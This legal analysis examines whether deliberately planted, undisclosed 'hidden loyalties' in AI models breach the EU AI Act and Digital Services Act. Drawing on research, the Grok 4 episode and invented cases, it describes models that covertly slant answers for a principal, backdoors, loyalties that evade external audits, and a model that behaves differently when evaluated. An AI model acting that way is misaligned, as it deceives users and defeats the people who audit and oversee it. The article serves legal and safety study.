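# Whether hidden loyalties in AI models breach the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act

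## What a hidden loyalty is and which EU rules could apply

A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed tendency, deliberately given to an AI model, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. A chatbot with such a loyalty might answer most questions normally and slant its answers only where its beneficiary has something to gain. Researchers usually call this a "secret loyalty" and the beneficiary the "principal". No EU law deals with hidden loyalties by name, but three general laws come closest. The AI Act regulates AI products and the models inside them, the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and the Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn through their work of breaches of certain EU laws and report them. By December 2026 no authority or court was known to have ruled on a hidden loyalty under any of the three, so whether and how they apply has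 to be argued from their text.

The term comes from a small and recent research literature. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when somebody has deliberately made its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators (the businesses that run products on the model), auditors or users. That actor, the principal, can be a foreign government, a corporation, an executive of the AI developer or anyone else with the means. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The report ranks the leaders of AI projects as a greater danger than government officials or foreign adversaries, because a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build loyal successors without any other human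 knowing.

Kwon and colleagues classify hidden loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model acts once they do. A narrow loyalty stays inactive until a particular password or signal appears, while a broad one leads the model to treat every conversation as a possible opportunity. Once the loyalty is active, the model may perform a single prearranged act, such as inserting one particular flaw into a program, or use its own judgment about what would help the principal. These two features are independent, so a loyalty triggered by one password could still let the model choose how to act. Researchers have built narrow examples, but Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods can produce broad ones. For a regulator, the difference is mainly that a broad loyalty is harder to prove. A prearranged act leaves specific evidence, whereas a broad loyalty leaves a slant across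 thousands of answers, any one of which could pass as an honest judgment.

Disclosure separates a hidden loyalty from an open one. Many developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave, and a developer could state there that its model favours the developer's own products. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, because people can read about them. Openness comes in degrees, though. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They repeated the questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used (a system prompt is the standing instruction that a company places ahead of every conversation). They found that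 xAI's edits had moved the answers to the right, sometimes after complaints from Musk. The edits were deliberate, but they fit the definition of a hidden loyalty poorly, because xAI lets users read Grok's prompts and the edits favoured a political tendency more than any one actor.

A hidden loyalty is intended, whereas a model can be biased without anyone having chosen its leanings. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis in which OpenAI's ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments while Google's Gemini overwhelmingly offered both sides. Emergent misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful tendencies that its developer never sought, is not a hidden loyalty either. A biased model and a loyal one can produce the same answers. They differ in who did what during development and why, and the evidence of that is usually held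 inside the company.

Hidden loyalties are harder to distinguish from backdoors. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker in an ordinary backdoor fixes both the trigger and the resulting behaviour in advance, whereas with a loyalty the attacker sets a goal and the model works out which actions serve it. This distinction fits broad loyalties well but narrow ones less well, since Kwon and colleagues also count models that perform one prearranged act. A backdoor that inserts a flaw for a foreign intelligence service is arguably a hidden loyalty too, but one that makes a model print gibberish at a code word is only sabotage, because it serves no identifiable principal.

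### The Grok 4 episode

The closest thing to a public example is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the model sometimes searched online for Musk's stance on an issue before offering an opinion. The data scientist Jeremy Howard was the first to document the behaviour. In Grok's response to one question about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), and the news site TechCrunch reproduced the pattern on other disputed subjects.

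The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in his blog post *Grok* that he asked the model which side it supported and demanded a one-word answer. The reasoning trace, which users can read, showed that the model searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and it answered "Israel". Results varied from run to run. Another user's trace showed that Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model ran several searches and returned a long comparison of arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that a harmless question about the best type of mango brought up no reference to Musk.

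Willison also obtained the system prompt, which contained no instruction to consult Musk and told the model to look for sources representing all parties. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and fell back on the owner's opinions when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same account on 15 July, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder, xAI had written that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. The revised prompt told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

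The case fits part of the definition. A chatbot on public sale gave special weight to one identifiable man's opinions, and xAI had not told users so, which is why Kwon and colleagues cite it. But there is no evidence that anyone intended this, and the favouring was poorly hidden, since anyone who opened the trace could see the searches. The evidence that it was an accident is also incomplete. Willison inspected the prompt but could not rule out a cause in training, and the remaining evidence is the company's own account. xAI had not then released a system card, the technical document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing, so outsiders had little to check that account against.

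### Four invented cases

Since the real record is so thin, invented cases are more useful for testing the law.

In the election case, the owner of a very large social media platform orders staff to make its built-in chatbot nudge undecided voters towards one party. The party is the principal, and the company knows about the loyalty, at least through the staff who carried out the order. The loyalty operates only in conversations that touch on politics, but the model generates its own wording there.

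The investor case is more ordinary. An AI assistant slightly tilts its advice towards the main investor in the company that developed it. For example, a user who asks it to compare two suppliers gets a comparison that favours the one the investor owns. Users might tolerate the same bias in a labelled advertisement, but here it is undisclosed.

In the software case, a coding model leaves weaknesses in certain customers' software for a foreign state to exploit, and works normally for everyone else. It can do this without changing anyone's opinion. The people harmed most may be the customers' clients, who have never used the model or heard of it.

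In the dormant case, an employee of a developer has planted a loyalty without the company's knowledge, and it has never affected an answer. Whoever discovers it can point to no victim, and the company can truthfully deny any intent. By xAI's account, an incident with Grok began similarly. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Grok temporarily refused to use sources which said that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking for confirmation. Users caught the change because they could read the prompt. A loyalty trained into the model would not appear in the prompt, and Kwon and colleagues report that proof-of-concept loyalties can already evade audits that test a model only from the outside.

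### Who and what the AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained core, and a system is a product built on it. For example, Grok 4 is a model, and the chatbot that people talk to is a system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Article 5, which contains the ban on manipulative techniques, covers AI systems. A different chapter imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many products. A loyalty will usually be in the model and take effect through a system, so the same loyalty can raise questions under both sets of rules, possibly for two different companies.

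A secret aim does not take a product outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of an AI system covers machines that infer how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and no provider would write a hidden loyalty into these. Rules that depend on a system's intended purpose will therefore tend to miss the loyalty, while rules based on a system's effects are more likely to cover it.

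Most duties under the AI Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. The Act applies to these providers wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

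In the election case, the platform company is the provider of the chatbot. If it built the chatbot on a model licensed from another firm, that firm ordinarily has the duties for the model. In the software case, a customer that writes code with the tainted tool is both a victim and a deployer with its own duties.

Article 2(1) lists providers, deployers, importers, distributors, certain product manufacturers, authorised representatives and affected persons, but not principals. An investor or a foreign state has obligations under the Act only if it also fits one of those roles. The same is true of the employee in the dormant case, who acts inside a company that is itself the provider. The Act can therefore apply to the company whose product carries the loyalty without applying to the person who wanted it there.

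Two further limits on the AI Act's scope mostly do not matter here. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that companies or states market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A coding tool on general sale is not exempt, because it is not marketed or used exclusively for those purposes, even if a foreign intelligence service benefits from its flaws. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5, so publishing a manipulative system openly would not exempt it from the ban.

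### Research, testing and internal use

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity from the Act before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Researchers who build a model with a hidden loyalty to find out whether auditors can detect it have a good claim to this second exemption, but a developer with a commercial product does not.

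On the ordinary reading, planting a loyalty in an unreleased model does not in itself breach the AI Act, though it may breach employment or criminal law. Article 2(8) contains no condition about what the company knew, so in the dormant case its exclusion ends when the company puts the model on the market, even though nobody in management knows about the loyalty. The end of the exclusion does not by itself mean that the company has breached a particular duty.

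It is harder to tell whether the Act applies when a company uses a model internally and releases it much later or never. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and treats the Act's application to such use as an open question. The Act may apply because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union, and deployers located in the Union are within scope in any case. The arguments against are the Act's two research exclusions and its definition of general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

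The text seems to support a distinction by type of use. A company whose legal department in Dublin works with an unreleased assistant has put a system into service for its own use, which is hard to call research. A company that uses an unreleased model to help design the next one has a much stronger claim to the research exclusion, and if the work happens in California, there may be no use in the Union. This is close to the scenario that most worries Forethought, in which a chief executive has loyal systems build loyal successors. The Act has the least force in that situation until one of the successors reaches the EU market.

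### The Digital Services Act and the Whistleblower Directive

Like the AI Act, the DSA is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national legislation. It governs online intermediaries whether or not they use AI. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. The DSA covers a hidden loyalty only if the model operates within a service that the DSA regulates. The election case easily meets this condition, and the Commission already opened DSA proceedings against X over its built-in chatbot in January 2026. A coding tool that a company sells directly to businesses would normally fall outside the platform rules.

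A directive, unlike a regulation, requires Member States to achieve a result through their own legislation. The Whistleblower Directive protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of the EU laws it covers. It does not regulate how AI behaves, so an insider's protection depends partly on whether a hidden loyalty breaches, or reasonably appears to breach, one of those laws.

### When the rules apply

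The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). That regulation, which amends the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, and added bans on sexual imagery that are unrelated to hidden loyalties. It did not change the dates for the manipulation ban or the general-purpose model duties.

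Under Article 111(3), providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their obligations. Grok 4 came out about three weeks before the cut-off, so if EU users could already access it then, xAI has the longer deadline for that model. The Article 5 ban on manipulative systems has no such grace period and has applied since February 2025 to products built on both old and new models. Model providers' duties took effect before the Commission could fine them. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported in 2025 that the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that enforcement began on that date.

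| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2021 | Deadline for Member States to write the Whistleblower Directive into national law |
| 17 February 2024 | DSA in full |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act definitions, scope and bans, including the ban on manipulative techniques |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for models first marketed from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining AI Act rules; Commission fines for general-purpose model providers |
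| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI systems built into regulated products |

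## Whether a hidden loyalty is a manipulative or deceptive technique under Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) is the closest the AI Act comes to banning hidden loyalties. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys either subliminal techniques, which work outside people's conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they would not otherwise have taken. The distortion must also cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to. All these conditions must be met, so a loyalty that involves none of the listed techniques falls outside the ban even if it distorts behaviour and causes harm.

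The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the guidelines were to apply once every language version was ready. All the translations have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The Commission presents its examples as indicative and wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches of them interfere the most with other people's freedoms and bring the highest fines. An argument that has to stretch the wording of Article 5 is therefore harder to make.

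### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to effects on groups as well as individuals. The final text also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even without intent, which the proposal had required.

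Without Parliament's additions, the ban would cover only subliminal techniques, and a hidden loyalty would probably fall outside it. The European Commission's guidelines give examples of such techniques, including images that flash by too quickly to register and messages masked by other sounds. By contrast, a user consciously reads every word of a slanted answer. The guidelines also list "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. This gives some support to the opposite view, because an assistant that describes one supplier at length and mentions its rival in passing does something similar. But if every unnoticed influence were subliminal, Parliament would have had little reason to add the other two categories.

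The Act defines neither purposefully manipulative techniques nor deceptive ones. The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence behaviour, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. One example is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their choices.

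A hidden loyalty is usually better described as deceptive than manipulative, because it can work without exploiting any psychological weakness as long as users trust the answers. Manipulation becomes more plausible when the model chooses its own methods and can adapt its approach to each user.

### Whether the system deploys a technique

A hidden loyalty is a disposition of the model, so the technique has to be something the system does because of that loyalty, such as making a false claim, leaving out a relevant fact or skewing a comparison. The European Commission reads the ban as covering systems that deploy certain techniques "or exhibit a specific manipulative behaviour". An authority would therefore need to identify the behaviour as well as the loyalty behind it.

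Detecting a hidden loyalty may be difficult. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) sorts what it calls hidden intentions, covert agendas in a model's answers that can steer users, into ten categories, including undisclosed commercial promotion and selective political framing. It reports examples of every category in publicly available models. The researchers also induced the behaviours in two small models and tested whether automatic detectors could find them. Simple classifiers did badly when a behaviour appeared in an unfamiliar context, scoring below 0.15 for several categories on a measure where 1 is perfect. Detectors based on language models either raised too many false alarms or missed rare cases. Real cases should be harder to detect, because the researchers had made the behaviours obvious and confined each to a single answer.

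They conclude that bans on manipulative AI are difficult to enforce, which seems right, but their legal reading is less reliable. They cite reports of mental health apps whose makers had prompted them to promote drugs without telling users, and call this a direct violation of the AI Act. It may well have been a deceptive technique, but the ban also requires that the technique distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

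The ban on a system that "deploys" manipulative or deceptive techniques can cover a loyalty that has never acted, even though such a system has not literally deployed anything yet. The ban covers placing a system on the market, which happens before most people can use it, so "deploys" must also refer to what the system will do. The European Commission expects providers not to release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited manner. Under that test, an authority would assess how likely the loyalty is to activate. A broad loyalty would easily meet the test, but a narrow one that activates only on a password known to one person might not.

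One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is close to a hidden loyalty. In it, a system learns to recognise when it is under evaluation, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight. The example suggests that a technique can count as deceptive when it deceives testers as well as when it deceives users. The other conditions still apply, so the technique must also impair somebody's decision, and significant harm must be likely.

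### Whether slanted selection of true facts is deception

A loyal model that lies about its principal's competitors is easy to classify as deceptive because it presents false information. A more careful model would make only accurate statements, but select and order them to favor its principal. Whether that is deception depends on how "misleading" is interpreted.

The best authority for treating a hidden loyalty as deception comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading or pressuring consumers. The European Commission recalls that the Court of Justice, in a 2013 case called *Trento Sviluppo*, held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. However, the Commission cites the case to explain distortion of behaviour, not to define deceptive techniques, and it treats the directive only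 as a source of inspiration. The directive also covers only consumers dealing with traders, so it does not protect voters or a company choosing a supplier. But the Commission also says that the AI Act complements the directive and that authorities must apply the two consistently. It would be odd if the same skewed comparison counted as misleading a shopper under one law but not the other.

AI companies' own standards support the same conclusion. OpenAI's published Model Spec lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways an assistant might steer a user. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes this as evidence that developers recognise the problem. A regulator could use such a document against the company that published it, although it is not a source of law and does not bind other companies.

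If an imperfect choice of facts counted as deception, every chatbot would break the rule daily, because every answer leaves something out. A model asked to compare two suppliers in three paragraphs must omit most of what is true about them, and reasonable people would disagree about what to include. A workable test is whether the answer as a whole gives a false picture, for instance by suggesting that two products are equally safe while omitting that one was recalled. A slight preference in wording would not meet that test, even if a hidden loyalty caused it.

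Finke and Casper's experiment shows how slight such preferences can be. They registered the design in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. They measured whether each company's models treated its own controversies more kindly than those of the other companies. They found strong evidence of this slant in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean always favouring their own company and disfavouring the rest. They point out that any usable model would score far below 1, so the figure understates the effect.

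A user showed Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's opinions and asked whether to change anything with regard to xAI. The model said no changes were needed and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk". Someone could honestly hold that opinion, so the evidence of a slant comes from the pattern across many answers, which Finke and Casper say ordinary use would not reveal. Since Article 5(1)(a) covers "a group of persons" as well as individuals, an authority could reasonably rely on such a pattern. It would still have to show that the pattern gave people a false picture rather than merely softening the tone.

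### Whether silence about the principal is enough

In most hidden loyalties, the model never mentions that it serves anyone. The European Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert and often benefiting the manipulator at the other person's expense. It describes lawful persuasion as transparent, meaning that the system's objectives are open and people get relevant and accurate information. A hidden loyalty has a concealed objective and benefits someone other than the user, so it fits the Commission's description of manipulation.

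Consumer law offers some further support. Under Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads by omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice, the intent is not apparent from the context, and the failure is likely to affect a consumer's decision. An assistant that recommends an investor's products as if it were neutral is close to that situation.

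A company's silence about its interests is hard to describe as a technique if its assistant's answers are not slanted. Suppose a company never mentions its main investor, but its assistant compares the investor's products fairly with others. Some users would like to know about the investor, but the assistant has not steered their decision. The Act's separate transparency rules do not require a chatbot to reveal its maker's financial interests. If silence alone could breach Article 5, the most severe rule in the Act would impose a disclosure duty that the transparency rules leave out. The better view is that the slanted answer is the technique, and silence about whose interests it serves makes it covert.

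### Whose purpose counts

The word "purposefully" in Article 5 seems to require intent. Every hidden loyalty is intentional, because somebody deliberately gave it to the model. The difficulty is that whoever wanted the loyalty may not be the company that sells the product.

The European Commission takes the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to cover systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might have learned manipulation from its training data, or by gaming the human ratings that developers use to improve it. The Commission takes the same view of deception. It also says that the provider, the deployer or the system itself may hold the objective of distorting behaviour, and it distinguishes that objective from the system's documented "intended purpose". On this reading, a hidden loyalty does not escape the ban merely because no document mentions it.

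An employee who secretly trains a loyalty into a model gives the system an implicit objective, which it can pursue whether or not the company knows. On the Commission's reading, that is enough to show a purposeful technique. Whether the company is responsible for what its employee did is a separate question.

A court could read the ban more narrowly than the Commission does and require that some human meant the system to manipulate people. Otherwise, the word "purposefully" in "purposefully manipulative" adds almost nothing. The phrase "the objective, or the effect" does not resolve this, because it describes the distortion and not the technique. The Future of Privacy Forum agrees with the Commission that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate, but its analysis relies on that phrase and on the Commission's guidelines. A planted loyalty would meet even the narrower test, since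 the executive, employee or foreign agent behind it intended the manipulation. The narrower reading would protect companies mainly where nobody can establish where a slant came from. This is true of the results in *Corporate Loyalty*, where Finke and Casper leave open whether developers caused the slant deliberately or by accident, or whether it emerged as a form of misalignment.

In the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", "purposefully" may apply only to "manipulative". The Commission's detailed discussion separates "purposefully manipulative techniques" from "deceptive techniques" and defines the latter by their objective or effect. If "purposefully" does not apply to deception, a regulator who can show that answers were misleading need not prove anyone's purpose at this stage, which is another reason to frame a hidden loyalty as deception.

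The European Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, which does not count as purposeful as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views may fit this exception, because xAI says they were unplanned and it soon changed the prompt. A planted loyalty fits badly, because somebody trained the model to favour the principal. A company's ignorance of the loyalty should not be enough on its own, even if the behaviour was an accident from its side, because the exception concerns whether the system's behaviour is incidental, not whether the provider knew about it.

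### Disclaimers and AI labels

The European Commission accepts that a generative system that incidentally produces false information (hallucinates) may not be using a deceptive technique. This applies in particular where the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built safeguards into it, and where the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections.

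A warning about hallucinations does not cover a hidden loyalty. The Commission defines hallucination as a technical flaw that produces fabricated or incorrect information the developers did not intend. Users who have read the warning expect occasional errors in any direction and can guard against them by checking facts. The warning does not prepare them for errors that consistently favour one party, and checking facts may not help if each one is true.

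Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. It also requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The Commission thinks these disclosures reduce the risk of deception, but that deceptive techniques might still fall under the Article 5 ban in some cases despite them. The disclosures do little about hidden loyalties, because knowing that a system is an AI doesn't tell users whose interests it serves. Some users may even trust it more because they assume that a machine has no interests.

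If a notice named the principal and explained the slant, the loyalty would no longer be hidden, and the Commission's description of lawful persuasion would fit it much better. The description would still not fit completely, because Recital 29 of the Act also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

### The contrast with the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

In July 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5. Point (ba) covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A new paragraph, 1a, sets out when a provider is responsible under these two bans, but it does not apply to the ban on manipulation.

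In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, paragraph 1a prohibits placing such a system on the market if its intended purpose is to generate the material. It also prohibits doing so if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaches the ban only by using the system for the purpose of generating the material. Paragraph 1a applies only to the two new points.

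Point (a) has no equivalent safeguards test, and lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from that. One is that the legislators wrote one for the image ban and chose not to write one for manipulation. The Commission's exception for incidental behaviour with preventive measures would then have no basis in the Act, and a provider could breach the manipulation ban however careful it had been. The other is that point (a) does not need such a test because it already has its own limits, including the word "purposefully" and the requirement of significant harm. The ban on generating certain images has no such limits, and without paragraph 1a it might cover any image generator that somebody misused once.

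The second explanation is more convincing, because it accounts for why the legislators needed the extra paragraph in one place but not the other. It also fits the Commission's view that operators' duties depend on their role and control over the system. That view matters in the software case, where the customer uses a tool that works against them. Read literally, point (a) prohibits the "use" of a deceptive system by anyone, including a deployer who is its victim. Paragraph 1a would expressly rule out that result, but under point (a) the customer has to rely on the Commission's more general statement that providers and deployers are each bound within their respective responsibilities.

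The difference could also decide the dormant case. Under a rule like paragraph 1a, a company would have a good defence if an employee had concealed the loyalty and the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Point (a) does not mention foreseeability for the technique, so its wording gives the company no such defence at this stage. The Commission considers foreseeability when it discusses the link between the technique and the harm.

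### When the ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies instead

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Applying it to a hidden loyalty would therefore avoid most of the difficulties about slanted facts and silence.

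The European Commission distinguishes the two bans by the dominant feature of the conduct. If a system would influence anyone in the same way, point (a) applies, even if some of the people affected are elderly or poor. If it targets a listed group or uses that group's weakness, point (b) applies. An assistant that recommends the investor's loans to everybody falls under point (a). If it promoted those loans more aggressively to users who had mentioned heavy debts, point (b) would be the better fit, because the Commission accepts that over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation. Loneliness does not qualify because anyone can experience it, so a loyalty that exploited lonely users would have to come under point (a).

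A loyal model might make such distinctions without being told to. Srivastav and colleagues cite research in which a model responded appropriately in most cases but subtly steered users who seemed vulnerable. The Commission would not automatically call this exploitation if the provider never targeted a group and the effect came from biased data. It would do so if the provider knew about unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and failed to correct it.

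### The four cases

The election case satisfies this part of the ban most clearly. The owner has ordered the chatbot to nudge undecided voters, so it has a human purpose on any reading. The model writes its own arguments for each voter, much like the Commission's example of personalised manipulation, and hides that it is working for a party. Users believe they are consulting a neutral assistant, whereas voters know whom a canvasser works for, so the company could not easily defend this as ordinary campaigning. It also could not treat one-sided answers as hallucinations, because they are not accidental and the Commission names elections as a sensitive context.

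In the investor case, much depends on how strongly the assistant favours the investor's product. If it conceals a serious defect in that product, or gives the rival's drawbacks and none of the investor's, the comparison is misleading and the technique is deceptive. If it only describes the investor's product a little more warmly, it is doubtful that this is a technique at all, particularly under a narrow interpretation. The European Commission says advertising is not manipulative in itself, but that is weak support for the company, because users can recognise an advertisement and have no reason to suspect the assistant.

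Article 5 fits the software case least well. The coding model supplies flawed code without trying to change what anyone believes or wants, and the customer's engineers install it because they think it is sound. If the model states that the code is secure, it is clearly deceptive because it presents false information. If it only delivers the code, an authority would have to argue that delivery implies the code meets the request. That argument is reasonable where a customer has asked for secure code, and less so where security never came up. Srivastav and colleagues include unsafe coding among the hidden intentions they describe because developers increasingly leave checking to the assistant. Even so, the ban is about influencing people's decisions, and a court that read it narrowly could regard planted flaws as sabotage, which falls under criminal and cybersecurity law.

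Whether a dormant loyalty is covered depends on how likely it is to affect the model's behavior. The company's ignorance of the loyalty does not rule out a breach, because the system itself can have the objective. But the loyalty has not yet produced a misleading answer, so an authority would need evidence of what would trigger it and what the model would then do. If the trigger is a topic that users raise every day, the system is reasonably likely to deceive people, and the authority need not wait until it has done so. If the trigger is a password that only the employee knew, and the employee has since left, an authority could show that the loyalty exists and still be unable to show that the system "deploys" anything.

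## Whether a hidden loyalty distorts decisions and causes significant harm

A slanted answer that is a deceptive technique breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if it also materially distorts people's decisions and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Experiments offer good evidence that slanted assistants change people's decisions. Harm is harder to establish, especially when a slant has only a small effect on each of many people.

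### What material distortion means

The Act does not define material distortion, so the European Commission draws on a consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under that directive, an authority must show that a misleading practice is likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, meaning somebody reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It does not have to prove that the practice changed anybody's purchase or that a fixed share of consumers fell for it. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this average consumer's decisions.

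The Commission applies a similar test to AI systems. An authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average individual in the group the system targets. If a system tailors its manipulation to each user, the authority can consider particular people instead. The distortion need not have happened yet, as long as scientific knowledge and information about real use indicate that the system can cause it. Experiments on other chatbots are therefore relevant evidence, even if nobody has tested the product under investigation.

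The influence must be more than minor. According to the European Commission, a decision is informed when the person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Users of an assistant with a hidden loyalty lack that last piece of knowledge, because nobody has told them whose interests it serves. An authority should still ask how much the missing knowledge mattered, because otherwise every hidden loyalty would count as appreciably impairing decisions, however slight its bias.

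The Commission treats an intention to distort behaviour as enough to meet the distortion requirement. If somebody planted a loyalty to change people's decisions, the authority does not have to measure the change. It must still show that changed decisions are at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so the size of the effect matters when assessing harm.

### Experiments with an undisclosed slant

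In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Republicans and Democrats discussed politics with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly gave each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral model and did not mention that it might be biased. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds among four departments, and could revise their division after talking to the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the funds by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

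About 54% of the participants with a biased model recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that this protected them, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. The biased and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques and differed mainly in which aspects of an issue they stressed, which suggests that selective emphasis can influence people without special rhetoric. However, the researchers had told the biased model which side to take on specific topics, and about half the participants who used it noticed, so this slant was probably cruder than a well-hidden loyalty. They also measured only immediate effects.

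*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the investor case. In two studies, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search page, which ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to steer them towards sponsored books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

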